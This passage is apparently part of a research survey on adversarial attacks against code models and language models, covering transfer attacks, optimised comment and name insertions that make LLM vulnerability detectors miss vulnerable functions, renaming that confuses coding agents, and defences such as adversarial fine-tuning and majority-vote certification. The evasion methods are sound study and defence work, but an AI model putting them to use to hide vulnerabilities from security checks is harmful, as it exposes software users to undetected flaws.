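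*Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (2023) gave early evidence that transfer attacks can work against large language models. Adversarial examples made on a small sequence-to-sequence model misled GPT-3.5 in 29.49% of cases and GPT-4 in 21.04%. Both models are long out of date, and the rates alone do not show how many of the errors any edit would have caused.

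### How to measure transfer

Researchers usually measure transfer by altering programs using only the source model, then recording the attack success rate on the target model. Some count only the programs that misled the source model, which usually gives a higher rate because it leaves out the failed attempts.

A transfer experiment needs a baseline of random edits of the same kind and size, because random edits alone can produce a high success rate. In Hort and colleagues' audit, two vulnerability detectors changed about half of their predictions after harmless, unoptimised edits. If examples prepared on the source model mislead the target 40% of the time and random edits mislead it 30% of the time, the work on the source model accounts for only ten percentage points. When a model's answers vary from run to run, the experiment also needs repeated runs on the unaltered programs.

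A further check is to count the predictions that change from wrong to right. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for clone detectors, including the open language model GPT-OSS-20B, in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*. After they rewrote programs from BigCloneBench, 3.50% of the model's answers went from right to wrong and 4.00% from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose by half a percentage point. On Google Code Jam programs, the figures were 22.50% and zero. An attack success rate counts only the changes from right to wrong, so it would record successes on BigCloneBench even though accuracy did not fall.

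### Examples built on three older models

*A Small Leak Sinks All* (Li and Tang, 2025) built adversarial examples on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder and tested them on three larger models. Its attack, HABITAT, only inserts code. It finds the places where an insertion is syntactically safe, masks each in turn, and keeps the three where masking moves the source model's vector for the program furthest. At each of the three, it chooses among six insertions: a branch that never runs, a loop that never runs, an unused variable, an uncalled function, a comment, and a statement that prints an empty string.

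HABITAT treats this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best-paying slot machine while still trying the others. It picks the insertion a with the highest value of

UCB(a) = Q(a) + α √(2 ln t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the estimated reward from a, N(a) is the number of times HABITAT has tried it, t is the total number of tries and α sets how much to explore. The second term is largest for insertions that it has rarely tried. The reward is the distance that the insertion moves the program's vector, plus a bonus if the attack succeeds. HABITAT stores what worked and can reuse one model's results when it attacks another.

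Li and Tang did run a random baseline on the older models. In authorship attribution, the basic version of the attack misled the models on an average of 25.92% of programs, and random insertions misled them on 16.88%. In defect detection, on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, the attack averaged 23.57% and random insertions 11.54%. Random insertions achieved about two thirds of the attack's success rate in authorship attribution and about half in defect detection.

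The next table gives the reported success rates on the larger models, for which there is no random baseline.

| Larger model | Programs | Made on CodeBERT | Made on CodeT5 | Made on UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama (7 billion parameters) | Authorship | 16.84% | 41.58% | 28.41% |
| StarCoder | Authorship | 9.47% | 9.90% | 6.72% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | Authorship | 15.79% | 6.93% | 7.95% |
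| Code Llama (7 billion) | Defects | 57.74% | 55.61% | 64.56% |
| StarCoder | Defects | 5.86% | 9.09% | 3.16% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | Defects | 23.43% | 25.67% | 15.82% |

However, Li and Tang asked the larger models whether the original and altered programs were functionally equivalent, not who wrote them or whether they contained a defect. They told each model to ignore comments, unused names and code that never runs, and counted the attack as successful when the model answered no. This question is closer to clone detection, and the models had given no earlier correct answer for the edit to overturn.

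The test also seems to have contained only equivalent pairs, since the recall and F1 scores are consistent only if precision was 100%. Attacks on a model that always answered "yes" would have had a 0% success rate, making the model look perfectly robust. StarCoder's low rates could therefore come from a bias toward "yes", and Code Llama's high rates from a bias toward "no". Including pairs of identical programs, or pairs that really differed, would have helped to rule this out. In addition, the Python statement that prints an empty string outputs a blank line, so "no" may have been the right answer for some authorship programs.

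Li and Tang suggest that fundamental differences in architecture explain the gap between Code Llama and StarCoder. But they describe large code models as decoder-only, which puts all three in the same broad architectural class. The models also differ in size and training data, and the experiment does not separate these factors.

Li and Tang also link better transfer to the distance between models' vectors, since CodeT5's vectors are much closer to Code Llama's than CodeBERT's are. CodeT5's examples did have the highest success rate against Code Llama on the authorship programs, but they had the lowest on the defect programs. The distance measure is also doubtful because it subtracts the vectors component by component, and components in the same position in two separately trained models have no particular relation to each other.

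### Reusing the same edits against six detectors

*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* is a better test of transfer because its target models performed vulnerability detection. The researchers collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from three datasets, removed duplicates, and asked six language models to label each function vulnerable or benign. One of them, CodeAstra, is a general model further trained for vulnerability detection. The others are general or code-oriented models that answered from a prompt.

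The attack used the gradients of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model, to find text that shifted the model's answers towards "benign" on ten functions. The researchers then put this text, unchanged, into thousands of other functions in five ways: as a variable name, in a comment, in two kinds of preprocessor directive (instructions the compiler handles before compiling the code), and in a branch that never runs. Each altered function required one query to the target.

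An attacker needs only one of the five edits to work, so the paper introduces a joint measure, complete resistance:

complete resistance = (vulnerable functions still detected after every edit) / (vulnerable functions detected before the attack)

The last column of the table gives its complement, the share of detected functions that at least one edit hid. The false alarm rates come from a separate set of 500 benign functions.

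| Model | Vulnerable functions detected | False alarms | Hidden by renaming | Hidden by dead branch | Hidden by any of five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04% | 16.8% | 34.66% | 59.79% | 99.68% |
| CodeAstra | 69.08% | 70.0% | 4.72% | 72.12% | 95.00% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 99.04% | not given | 1.31% | 1.58% | 87.72% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42% | 11.0% | 26.94% | 63.15% | 99.38% |
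| GPT-4o | 46.00% | 36.2% | 31.09% | 19.09% | 87.00% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.62% | 54.4% | 10.62% | 17.58% | 44.04% |

The results for StarCoder2-15B show why the joint measure is useful. Four of the edits made the model miss 4% or fewer of the functions it had detected, but one of the preprocessor edits made it miss 86.83%. Without that edit, the model would have appeared highly robust.

Most of these models were poor detectors even before anyone attacked them. CodeAstra flagged benign functions about as often as vulnerable ones, so its answers barely helped to tell them apart. GPT-5-mini did best, but it still flagged more than half of the benign functions. Many of the correct answers that the attack overturned may have been little better than guesses, as with CodeBERT on FFmpeg and QEMU.

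The evidence that the prepared text mattered is strong for comments but weak for names. Random comment text of the same length succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the optimised text. Random renaming hid 7% to 30% of functions, depending on the model, and transferred renaming hid 1% to 35%, so the ranges largely overlap. The paper gives no random baseline for the five edits together, although five attempts of any kind will succeed more often than one.

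Random instability can't explain most of the errors, however. Across five of the models, 1,558 benign functions were labelled correctly before the edits, and none of those labels changed afterwards. If the edits had only made the models' answers vary at random, some of those labels should have changed to "vulnerable".

The size of the source model also matters. Against Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, replacement names prepared on the versions with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 26.94% for names prepared on the 14-billion version. Both smaller source models are larger than CodeBERT and belong to the same family as the target, so names prepared on CodeBERT would probably rarely succeed against a model of this size.

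Models resist transfer attacks much more easily than direct ones. When the researchers optimised the names on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself, the success rate rose from 26.94% to 92.60%. Optimising comments on StarCoder2-15B itself raised the rate from 4.00% to 69.59%. Optimising on the Qwen model took about 20 hours on one high-end GPU, but the attacker could then reuse the result on any number of functions. Against GPT-5-mini, a stronger source model raised the success rate of renaming only from 10.62% to 13.4%. Nobody outside OpenAI can optimise an attack directly on GPT-5-mini, so its resistance may be real or may only reflect the attackers' lack of access.

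Removing comments and preprocessor directives before the code reaches the model stops three of the five edits completely. It does not stop renaming or dead branches, and it changes some answers on unaltered code. Llama 3.1 detected 1,552 vulnerable functions before this cleaning and 1,685 after, which suggests that comments had been affecting its answers.

### Direct attacks on newer fine-tuned classifiers

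Newer code models seem to be no safer than CodeBERT when they are fine-tuned as classifiers and attackers can query them directly. Duan and colleagues ran Strike and CODA against StarCoderBase-1B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B in vulnerability detection, using the same procedure as for the older models. On Qwen, Strike succeeded on 99.96% of the correctly classified programs with an average of 806 queries, and CODA succeeded on 96.18% with an average of 1,549. Strike also outperformed CODA on StarCoderBase.

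Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B has about 12 times as many parameters as CodeBERT, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 61.86% against 63.76%. On a test set of 2,732 programs, an attack success rate of 99.96% leaves less than one correct answer per run on average. Because the rate is so close to 100%, as it was for the distilled version of CodeBERT, the result can't show whether the newer model is easier or harder to mislead. It does show that newer pre-training did not make the model robust on this dataset, where every model is a weak detector. Both models are also small by current standards. In authorship attribution, *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* likewise found no advantage for larger fine-tuned models.

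### Fine-tuned and prompted clone detectors

Prompted models look better in clone detection. Xu and colleagues compared trained detectors, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, with four language models that answered a yes-or-no question without training on clone pairs. They rewrote the second program in each pair without consulting any detector, using 51 kinds of edit that included renaming, inserting code and changing loops. They found no compilation errors in the altered contest programs they could check, and the 1,165 they could run and compare behaved as before on the test inputs. For the BigCloneBench methods, they could check only the syntax.

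Each cell gives the F1 score before and after the rewriting. OJClone consists of C solutions to programming exercises.

| Detector | Type | BigCloneBench | Google Code Jam | OJClone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | fine-tuned | 94.03 → 78.49 | 94.06 → 19.89 | 99.70 → 52.93 |
| GraphCodeBERT | fine-tuned | 94.48 → 83.44 | 94.83 → 11.76 | 99.32 → 64.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | prompted | 55.17 → 47.92 | 83.72 → 68.34 | 85.92 → 82.95 |
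| GPT-OSS-20B | prompted | 40.60 → 40.91 | 99.24 → 73.20 | 93.93 → 91.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | prompted | 29.73 → 14.79 | 98.48 → 57.55 | 96.50 → 82.55 |
| Jev | prompted | 39.69 → 38.43 | 99.75 → 91.44 | 93.62 → 92.47 |

On the contest programs, three of the four prompted models are more accurate than CodeBERT before the attack, and all four lose far less accuracy under it. Jev, which returns a decision score instead of text, loses eight points, compared with 74 for CodeBERT. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a current model, never mistook a non-clone for a clone, but the share of true clones it recognised fell from 97.0% to 40.4%. On BigCloneBench, all the prompted models perform poorly even before the attack, perhaps because they have not learned how that dataset defines a clone, so their small losses there do not show that they are robust.

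Some of the difference may come from CodeBERT's 512-position limit, because inserted code makes the programs longer. Xu and colleagues note that input processing affects how the losses appear. The experiment also involved no search for the most damaging edit, so an attacker could presumably do more damage to every model in the table.

Prompting does less well in vulnerability detection. *Beyond True or False* (2026) applied 26 kinds of behaviour-preserving edit to programs from the Juliet suite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score fell by 16 points in one set of results and 46 in another. On BigVul functions, *SoK* (2025) found that a fine-tuned UniXcoder was more accurate than the language models and that accuracy on unaltered code was a poor predictor of robustness.

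### Frontier models working as agents

The newest models in these experiments worked as agents, which read files, run tools and revise their approach over many steps. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a whole codebase and asked for an input that triggers its vulnerability. The answer is easy to check, because the input must crash the vulnerable version and leave the patched version running. The task is much harder than choosing between two labels, and guessing does not help.

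Six simple edits had the following effects on GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked through OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| `if`-`else` changed to `switch` | 65.0% |
| Dead code inserted | 53.3% |
| Loops changed to recursive functions | 31.6% |
| Identifiers renamed | 23.3% |

Renaming did the most damage, lowering the success rate by 40 points. That is far more than the variation between runs, since the rate on the original code stayed between 62% and 65% in repeated tests. The smaller differences are less certain. The rates are consistent with 20 programs run three times each, in which case a five-point difference is only three of the 60 runs. Zhu and colleagues also selected programs that the same model could already solve in their original form, which may exaggerate the effect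 of any change.

An agent can improve bad names, though, by rewriting the code before it starts its task. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol an extra budget for rewriting and told it which edit to expect, it regained an average of 25.9 percentage points on the simple edits. It regained only 3.5 points on changes modelled on developers' real commits, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. These changes reduced its average success rate to 36.8%. They also reduced GPT-6 Sol's success rate by about 40% in relative terms and Claude Opus 5's by about a third.

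The software around a model also affects its robustness. *A Jagged Frontier* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on repairing bugs in rewritten codebases and ran each model in two agent programs. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the most robust models in one program and the least robust in the other, so ranking the models makes little sense without saying how they were run.

### Which findings carry over

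Sensitivity to names clearly persists in models newer than CodeBERT, since it affects GPT-5.6 Sol on a task where names have no bearing on the answer. Rewrites such as `for` to `while` may also still have a weaker effect than renaming, since changing `if` to `switch` had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can still be very accurate on ordinary code and lose much of that accuracy after a rewrite, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did on the contest programs.

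The near-total success rates of CODA and Strike may not carry over to prompted models. In these experiments, both attacks ran only on fine-tuned classifiers, which return a probability for each class. A prompted model often returns only text, so the attacks would have to search with much less information or estimate those probabilities from repeated answers.

Transfer from the older models to current ones is also unproven. Li and Tang asked the larger models a different question, and the edits that did transfer to GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini came from a source model about 100 times the size of CodeBERT. A direct test would be to submit examples made on CodeBERT to a frontier model, ask it the original question and compare the results with those from random edits. For authorship attribution, none of these experiments even tested whether a prompted frontier model can identify the author of a restyled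 program.

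## Retraining and certification experiments

Adversarial fine-tuning adds examples that misled a classifier, such as a function in which `buffer` was renamed to `queue`, to the training data with their correct labels and trains the classifier again. Its reported benefits vary widely. In vulnerability detection, retraining CodeBERT on ALERT's examples corrected 88% of its errors on other ALERT examples in one evaluation and 26% in another. Another defence leaves the classifier unchanged and takes a majority vote over its predictions on many randomly altered copies of each program. In principle, this can guarantee that a certain number of edits will not change the answer.

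### How adversarial fine-tuning works

The procedure begins with an attack on the target model, using labelled programs. Each altered program x′ keeps the label y of its original, because its behaviour is the same, and joins the training data. Retraining then looks for model parameters θ that minimise

Σ ℓ(M_θ(x), y) + Σ ℓ(M_θ(x′), y)

where the first sum covers the original training programs, the second covers the adversarial examples, and ℓ is the classification loss. The examples x′ stay fixed while the model changes. Attacking the model again after every update would be more thorough, but an attack on a single program can take hundreds or thousands of queries, so researchers usually attack once and retrain once.

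Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the whole training set, skipping programs that the target model misclassified or that had no local variable to rename. For each remaining program, they added one altered version to the training set, either the first that misled the model or, if none did, the one that lowered its confidence most. They then tested the retrained models on the adversarial examples that ALERT had made from the test set in their main experiment. The original models' accuracy on these examples was 0% because the set contained only attacks that had succeeded against them. After retraining, accuracy averaged 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT.

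Tian and colleagues split the test set into two halves. They retrained each model on the original training data plus adversarial examples made from the first half, then tested it on successful adversarial examples made from the second half. Duan and colleagues used the same split when they evaluated Strike.

### Why the same remedy scores 88% and 26%

The first two evaluations both include models retrained and tested on ALERT's examples. The table gives the share of those test examples that each retrained model classified correctly.

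| Task | Model | ALERT's evaluation | CODA's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 88.11% | 26.27% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 89.04% | 17.35% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 87.31% | 72.46% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 91.70% | 84.29% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 87.36% | 56.25% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 96.21% | 78.67% |

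The amount of adversarial training data is one likely cause. In vulnerability detection, the training set has 21,854 functions, and ALERT's evaluation could add nearly that many altered versions, which would then make up almost half of the enlarged set. CODA's evaluation draws on half of the test set, or 1,366 functions, of which CodeBERT classifies about 870 correctly. Those 870 examples make up only about 4% of the enlarged training set.

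However, quantity can't be the whole explanation. The imbalance is even greater in clone detection, with up to 90,102 altered pairs in one evaluation and about 1,940 in the other, but CodeBERT's two scores there are only 15 points apart. A clone detector is nearly always right on ordinary code, and it has plenty of other evidence to use once training reduces its reliance on names. A vulnerability detector with 64% accuracy has much less other evidence to use, so it may need far more examples before renaming stops changing its predictions.

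The protocols also differ in whether the model trains on the original of each altered program. In ALERT's evaluation, the training set includes the original function with the same label. The model therefore trains on thousands of pairs that differ only in their names, which directly trains it to ignore names. In CODA's evaluation, the originals come from the test set, and the model trains only on the altered versions of them.

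The starting point for retraining could also matter. A model retrained from the public pre-trained version will make somewhat different mistakes from the attacked model, even without any adversarial examples. A model that continues from the attacked version, with only 4% new data, may keep most of its old mistakes. CodeBERT's 26.27% looks like the second case, because guessing between two classes would have corrected about half of the examples. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Repeating CODA's protocol with steadily more adversarial examples would be a simple way to begin.

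### Retraining against one attack and testing with another

A developer does not know which attack a model will face, so retraining is more useful if it also helps against attacks other than the one that supplied the examples. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on ALERT's examples also helped against MHM-NS, but less than against ALERT itself. The retrained CodeBERT correctly classified 87.59% of ALERT's examples and 67.89% of those from MHM-NS. In clone detection, the retrained GraphCodeBERT's accuracy was 91.70% on ALERT's examples and 48.28% on those from MHM-NS. Both attacks use the same list of names, so the retrained model had learned something fairly specific to ALERT's search.

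Tian and colleagues tested every combination of three attacks. These figures are averages over their three models and five tasks.

| Retrained on examples from | Tested on CARROT | Tested on ALERT | Tested on CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 56.40% | 51.56% | 49.65% |
| ALERT | 46.57% | 58.94% | 58.15% |
| CODA | 62.19% | 65.67% | 73.95% |

CODA's examples are the most useful in every column, even against ALERT's own attack. They combine new names with new loops and branches, so they cover more of what the other attacks do. They also mislead the target model more often. All three training sets contain the same number of altered programs, but when an attack fails, it contributes an example that the model already classifies correctly, which probably teaches the model less.

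There are exceptions. In vulnerability detection, CodeT5 corrected 49.11% of ALERT's examples after retraining on examples from ALERT and 44.26% after retraining on examples from CODA. Tian and colleagues suggest that examples from the same attack resemble each other, which makes the test easier for a model retrained on that attack.

In the Strike evaluation of vulnerability detection, retraining on Strike's examples corrected an average of 68.62% of its test examples across CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. Retraining on CODA's examples corrected 55.36%, and retraining on ALERT's corrected 50.84%, about the same as guessing. Attacks that only rename identifiers were more useful in clone detection, where retraining on examples from ITGen and BeamAttack corrected 77.69% and 75.06% of Strike's examples. Duan and colleagues say these results describe fixed sets of altered programs, not robustness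 in general.

Retraining has little effect on clean accuracy in these experiments. Across Tian and colleagues' 15 combinations of model and task, average clean accuracy was 86.75% before retraining, 86.91% after retraining on CODA's examples and 86.40% after retraining on ALERT's. CodeBERT lost about one point in vulnerability detection after retraining on ALERT's examples. Duan and colleagues found no noticeable loss. Yang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for their retrained models, although their protocol changes the training data the most.

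### What stored examples cannot show

A robust model has to withstand every permitted rewrite of a program, but a test on stored examples checks only one, which the attack chose to mislead the model as it was before retraining. Suppose ALERT misled the original detector by renaming `data` to `values` and `len` to `size` in the function `last`. The retrained detector may handle that version correctly and still fail on `items` and `count`, which ALERT did not try because its search had already succeeded.

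Scores on stored examples also rise for reasons unrelated to robustness. Wen and colleagues tested whether examples made against one of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 would mislead the other two, without any adversarial fine-tuning. ALERT's successful examples misled the other models only 30% of the time on average, so those models classified about 70% of them correctly simply because the examples had been tailored to a different model. An accuracy of 88% after retraining is still an improvement, but 70% is a fairer baseline than 0%.

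The better test is to attack the retrained model from scratch. Wen and colleagues did this after retraining on successful adversarial examples from half of the test set. They ran seven search methods, including ALERT, MHM and a version of RNNS, and chose candidate names the way ALERT does. The table shows their results averaged over the seven methods and the three models.

| Task | Success rate before retraining | Fall on stored examples | Success rate of a fresh attack | Fall under a fresh attack |
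|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 63.2% | 15.8 points | 55.2% | 8.0 points |
| Clone detection | 16.3% | 10.0 points | 9.3% | 7.0 points |
| Authorship attribution | 50.9% | 24.8 points | 47.3% | 3.6 points |

The attack success rates before retraining cover the whole test set, while those after retraining cover only the held-out half, so the comparison is approximate. Results on the stored examples overstate the benefit of retraining in all three tasks. In authorship attribution, retraining halves the attack success rate on stored examples, but a fresh attack succeeds almost as often as before. Clone detection shows the smallest fall in percentage points on stored examples, but most of that fall remains under a fresh attack, which succeeds over 40% less often than before retraining.

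In two cases, both in vulnerability detection, attacks succeeded slightly more often after retraining. Greedy search's success rate rose from 61.19% to 62.43% of programs, and beam search's rose from 62.21% to 65.22%, while MHM's fell from 61.99% to 43.03%. Unlike MHM, greedy and beam search always pick the best candidates available, so retraining may have stopped many names from misleading the model, but not the most misleading ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that the set of possible names is too large and disconnected for a model to learn, so that a tester can always find one it has not learned to handle.

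Across their four tasks, they report an average success rate of 37.09% after retraining, counting only names chosen by ALERT's method. The same calculation gives about 41% with their own list, which ranks each name by how little it changes the vector of the whole program.

The size of the accuracy gains casts some doubt on this experiment. Retraining raised accuracy in authorship attribution by 22.22 points for six of the seven search methods, and by 21.88 points for the genetic algorithm. A rise of 22.22 points would result if the three models, tested on 66 files each, went from 154 correct answers out of 198 to a perfect score. Accuracy in vulnerability detection rose by 14 to 19 points, on a dataset where other methods rarely gain more than a few. A few hundred renamed functions are unlikely to produce such gains, and some of the test programs may have been in the retraining data. A model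 that has memorised a program is probably harder to mislead on it, so the true benefit of retraining could be smaller than the figures in the table.

### Earlier training methods

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) introduced SPACE, which aims to make models robust during training by altering the vectors that represent a program's identifiers instead of choosing new names. Because vectors vary continuously, SPACE can use gradients to find the small change that would raise the loss most, and it can repeat this throughout training with little computation. It applies the same change to every occurrence of an identifier and leaves keywords alone.

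ALERT's success rate against the resulting GraphCodeBERT vulnerability detector was 65.89%, compared with 76.95% against an ordinary model. The 76.95% figure is identical to the one in ALERT's original evaluation, although the ordinary models in the two papers have different clean accuracies, so it may have been reused. A better comparison is a model that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary code transformations, against which ALERT succeeded 75.91% of the time. SPACE therefore lowered the rate by about ten points, and clean accuracy rose from 64.06% to 66.12%. This modest improvement is similar in size to what Wen and colleagues later found with fresh attacks, and much smaller than the near-complete repair suggested by tests on stored examples.

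*CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) trained for robustness during pre-training as well as fine-tuning. Pre-training used contrastive learning, in which the network learned to give similar vectors to a program, a randomly altered version and an adversarially altered version, while keeping unrelated programs apart. Fine-tuning used adversarial training, with a staggered schedule for generating new adversarial programs. In clone detection, CLAWSAT improved both accuracy and robustness by only about 1% over an earlier contrastive method.

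### Certification by majority vote

Every result so far depends on the attacks that researchers ran. A certificate would rule out any successful attack up to a certain size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first such certificate for code models. Their method, EnBecome, adapts randomised smoothing, an established technique in image recognition, and needs only the model's predicted labels.

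EnBecome makes 100 copies of each program. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes random characters in them, changing every occurrence in the same way. For example, `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. The model classifies all the copies, and EnBecome returns the most common label. Adversarial names are usually chosen precisely, so the random changes are meant to spoil their effect in most copies while leaving enough of the program intact for the model to classify it correctly.

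The certificate comes from asking how many votes an attacker could change. Suppose that a program has h identifiers, that each copy keeps k of them intact and hides the rest completely, and that the attacker has renamed r. In some copies, all r renamed identifiers are among the hidden ones. Such a copy is identical to the corresponding copy of the original program, so the model must give the same answer. The attacker can affect only copies in which at least one renamed identifier survives, and these occur with probability

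β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Let g be the probability that the model classifies a random copy of the original program correctly. The 100 votes give only an estimate of g, so Han and colleagues calculate a lower limit g_low and an upper limit g_high. The majority answer cannot change if

g_low − β · g_high > 0.5

The certified radius is the largest r for which this holds. The guarantee is statistical, with a default confidence of 99.9%.

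Suppose a function has ten identifiers and each copy keeps one, so β = r/10. If all 100 copies receive the correct label, g_low is 0.933 and g_high is almost 1. With four renamed identifiers, the left-hand side is about 0.933 − 0.4 = 0.533, and the certificate holds. With five it is 0.433, and the certificate fails. Even a unanimous vote therefore certifies the label against renaming at most four of the ten identifiers.

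Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 identifiers in vulnerability detection, where functions average 6.55 identifiers, and 2.39 in clone detection, where the average is 8.20. The radius averages 29% of each program's identifiers in vulnerability detection and 31% in clone detection. In a second experiment on vulnerability detection, CodeBERT's radius averages 1.85 identifiers and 22% of each program's identifiers. These radii are small compared with the three and a half to six variables that RNNS and ALERT renamed per successful attack in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

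### Gaps in the guarantee

The proof assumes that the selected identifiers are hidden, but EnBecome only misspells them. If an attacker renames `buffer` to `queue`, hiding the name makes the copies of the original and renamed programs identical. Random edits might produce `bufQfer` and `quQeue`, so the model can still tell the copies apart and may classify them differently. The published radii are therefore not strict guarantees for the classifier that Han and colleagues tested. A version that replaced each selected name with a fixed placeholder would fit the proof, though its accuracy might be lower.

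The term β · g_high has a smaller problem. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the model is no more likely to answer correctly when a renamed identifier's original name survives, but the original name may well help it. Using β alone would be safe and would make almost no difference when the vote is nearly unanimous.

Even a sound certificate would cover only renaming, not dead code or rewritten loops. It also would not show that the model's answer is correct, since a detector that called every function safe would have an unlimited radius. Two larger models in the study, StarCoder and Code Llama, had accuracies of 50.14% and 48.16% on vulnerability detection before the defence, so their certified radii of 1.74 and 1.02 identifiers are very weak evidence that they are reliable.

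### How well the vote works in practice

Han and colleagues also measured attack success rates on CodeBERT. They compared EnBecome with SPACE and with RoPGen, the defence from authorship research that trains on restyled programs.

| Task | Attack | No defence | RoPGen | SPACE | EnBecome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | MHM | 36.12% | 20.50% | 23.40% | 8.80% |
| Vulnerability detection | ALERT | 46.80% | 21.47% | 29.85% | 8.74% |
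| Vulnerability detection | CODA | 44.39% | 23.34% | 28.64% | 11.70% |
| Clone detection | MHM | 8.71% | 2.19% | 5.76% | 0.95% |
| Clone detection | ALERT | 17.73% | 3.92% | 10.64% | 1.36% |
| Clone detection | CODA | 38.10% | 10.51% | 21.03% | 1.68% |

EnBecome has the lowest rate in every row, and it helps against CODA even though the certificate does not cover CODA's structural changes. Clean accuracy rises from 61.86% to 62.15% in vulnerability detection and stays at 96.72% in clone detection. CodeBERT can apparently reach its usual accuracy on these tasks without correctly spelled names, although a well-chosen wrong name can still change its prediction.

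The protection was weaker with other models. ALERT's success rate in vulnerability detection fell from 79.11% to 25.46% on GraphCodeBERT and from 77.88% to 13.32% on CodeT5.

These figures may have the same weakness as the retraining results. Han and colleagues calculate the success rate over a prepared set of adversarial examples, and they do not describe an attack that searches against the vote itself. Such an attack would look for names that still fool the model after random misspelling. It could be guided by the share of copies the model classifies correctly, much as ALERT is guided by the model's confidence. Each query would require 100 calls to the model, so an attack that normally takes 1,000 queries would need 100,000 calls. This would hinder an attacker, but it does not prove that the defence is safe.

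EnBecome's calls to the model also slow down classification for the defender. Classifying one function took 0.724 seconds with EnBecome, compared with 0.015 for SPACE and 0.010 for RoPGen, and a clone pair took 1.535 seconds. But EnBecome needs no retraining, which took RoPGen about 39 hours for vulnerability detection and 95 hours for clone detection. Using 1,000 or 10,000 copies instead of 100 did not lower ALERT's success rate any further.

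Han and colleagues did not test authorship attribution. Random misspelling would probably reduce accuracy more on that task, because it relies partly on a programmer's choice of names.

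## Comparing attack success rates across the three tasks

In published results, clone detection looks like the most robust of the three tasks. ALERT succeeds against CodeBERT on 27.79% of clone pairs, 35.78% of authorship files and 53.62% of vulnerability detection functions. CODA and RNNS also have their lowest success rates in clone detection, against every model they attacked. But these evaluations all use the same three datasets, one per task, which differ in programming language, kind of program and number of classes (66 for authorship attribution, two for each of the others). Any of these differences could affect the ranking.

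### Other datasets give other rankings

ALERT's 53.62% attack success rate in vulnerability detection was measured on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions of Devign. Du and colleagues measured 4.23% on OWASP and 0.14% on the Java part of Juliet. Vulnerability detection can therefore be the easiest or the hardest of the three tasks to attack, depending on the dataset.

Du and colleagues' main experiments use Java for both clone detection and vulnerability detection. In these experiments, clone detection no longer has a clearly higher attack success rate. Its rate is higher in eight of the 15 combinations of attack and model. The four renaming attacks average a success rate of 30.4% in clone detection and 23.6% in vulnerability detection. Only StyleTransfer, which does not change names, is consistently less successful in clone detection.

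Attack success rates also depend on the clone detection dataset. ALERT's average success rate against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART is about 10% on BigCloneBench and 21% on Google Code Jam. The dataset can also change which model is easier to attack. BeamAttack's success rate on BigCloneBench is 22.43% against CodeBERT and 13.14% against PLBART, but on Google Code Jam it is 11.84% against CodeBERT and 47.32% against PLBART.

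Clean accuracy predicts ALERT's success better than the task does. The table lists results against CodeBERT from three evaluations. Two rows come from CODA's evaluation, which also covered problem recognition and defect prediction (a four-class task on contest programs).

| Task and data | Classes | Clean accuracy | ALERT's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection, Devign | 2 | 63.76% | 53.62% |
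| Defect prediction, CodeChef | 4 | 84.37% | 65.15% |
| Authorship attribution, Google Code Jam | 66 | 90.35% | 35.78% |
| Clone detection, BigCloneBench (Du and colleagues) | 2 | 96.32% (F1) | 14.48% |
| Clone detection, BigCloneBench (Yang and colleagues) | 2 | 96.97% | 27.79% |
| Problem recognition, Online Judge | 104 | 98.18% | 10.04% |
| Vulnerability detection, OWASP | 2 | 98.70% | 4.23% |

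The attack success rate mostly falls as clean accuracy rises, probably because a model that is nearly always right also tends to be right by a wide margin. But MHM overturned 57.12% of CodeBERT's correct answers on OWASP, where clean accuracy is highest. The distilled clone detector that Awal and colleagues tested kept an accuracy of about 96%, yet every attack overturned at least 95% of its correct answers.

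### The same attack in different papers

Two rows in the table describe the same attack on the same selection of BigCloneBench pairs. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 27.79%, while Du and colleagues, who say they kept ALERT's original settings, report 14.48%. Both experiments attacked nearly 3,900 pairs, so chance in the choice of test pairs can't explain the 13-point gap.

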